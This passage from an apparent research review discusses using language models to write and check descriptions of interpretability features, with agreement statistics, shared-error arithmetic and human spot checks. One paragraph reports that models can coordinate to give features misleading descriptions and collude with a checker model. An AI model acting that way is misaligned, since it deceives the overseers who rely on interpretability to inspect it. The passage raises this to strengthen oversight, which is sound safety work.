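Judging whether a description is plausible is harder, but models still do well by this measure. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged descriptions of 40 features, and an automated score matched one researcher's pass-or-fail decisions on 38 features and the other's on 37. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a language model judged whether turning up a feature had produced a particular effect in a piece of text. It agreed with a person 92% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. But the people had seen the model's note on the effect before answering,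 which may have made them more likely to agree.

Models and people also agree fairly well on whether a feature concerns safety. In *SAFER*, GPT-4o and human raters scored 500 random features for relevance to safety on a five-point scale. They gave more than 80% of the features the same score and never differed by more than two points.

Agreement is lower when the question calls for more judgment. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared people's answers with language models' answers to three questions about explanations of a model's inner workings. On the same scale from chance to perfect agreement, agreement between people and models was 0.86 and 0.75 on two questions about the final explanation, but 0.48 on whether the plan for testing it was sound. People also agreed less with one another on the question about the plan.

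In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used a language model and people to find features that control personality traits such as extraversion. The language model judged whether turning each candidate feature up or down changed the answers as expected, and people then checked its judgments. Many traits that people would want to veto, such as flattery and overconfidence, seem closer to personality than to word patterns, so they may need a similar check.

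### When models share errors

A language model's approval of a description means less if the same model wrote it. A model that takes "under her belt" to be about clothing when it writes a description may make the same mistake when checking it. Using one model for both tasks is still common. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5 both to write and to score descriptions, and in DECODE, Llama scored its own descriptions and those of the other two explainers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models can favor their own work, but argue that the risk is smaller when the scorer classifies passages instead of rating quality.

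A checker can miss many more wrong descriptions if it makes the same errors as the writer. Suppose 38 of 100 descriptions are wrong, and the checker normally catches 80% of wrong descriptions. If its errors are independent of the writer's, about 8 wrong descriptions get through. If it makes the same error as the writer on half of the 38, it passes all 19 of those and about 4 of the others, so about 23 get through.

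Using models from different companies should make shared mistakes less likely. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated how coherent features were, and their ratings correlated at 0.74. But both models saw the same 15 passages for each feature, chosen because the feature was strongly active on them, so they could still have made the same mistakes.

Checking a description against different evidence may be more useful than getting a second opinion on the same evidence. For example, one model could write a description from the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and another could test it on passages that activate the feature less strongly and on text generated with the feature turned up. People could then examine the features on which the two models disagree.

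Models could also write deceptive descriptions on purpose. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that language models can coordinate to give features misleading descriptions. Having another model check the descriptions would offer little protection if the two were working together, so people should look at some of the original passages themselves.

### What remains for people to decide

If models do most of the reviewing, people can concentrate on disputed cases, but they also need to check some of the cases where all the reviewers agree. One of the DECODE experts suggested showing users a random sample of the features that the classifier was confident about. In the invented case, three reviewers would accept about 963 concepts, including roughly 20 unwanted ones. A careful check of 100 randomly chosen accepted concepts would find about two unwanted ones on average, with about an 11% chance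 of finding none. Such a check can show that the process is missing unwanted concepts, but it won't find most of them.

People also have to decide what counts as unwanted. A written constitution of the kind McGrath proposes can't settle every case. For example, a principle against flattery leaves open whether a model should praise a child's first poem.

The methods for combining ratings are less suitable for such decisions because they assume every question has a right answer and treat disagreement as error. That assumption makes sense when people are deciding whether an image shows a mountain goat. But if seven people want a model to stop making jokes and three enjoy them, the three haven't made a mistake, and asking more people won't show which group is right. The developer could follow the majority or let users choose.
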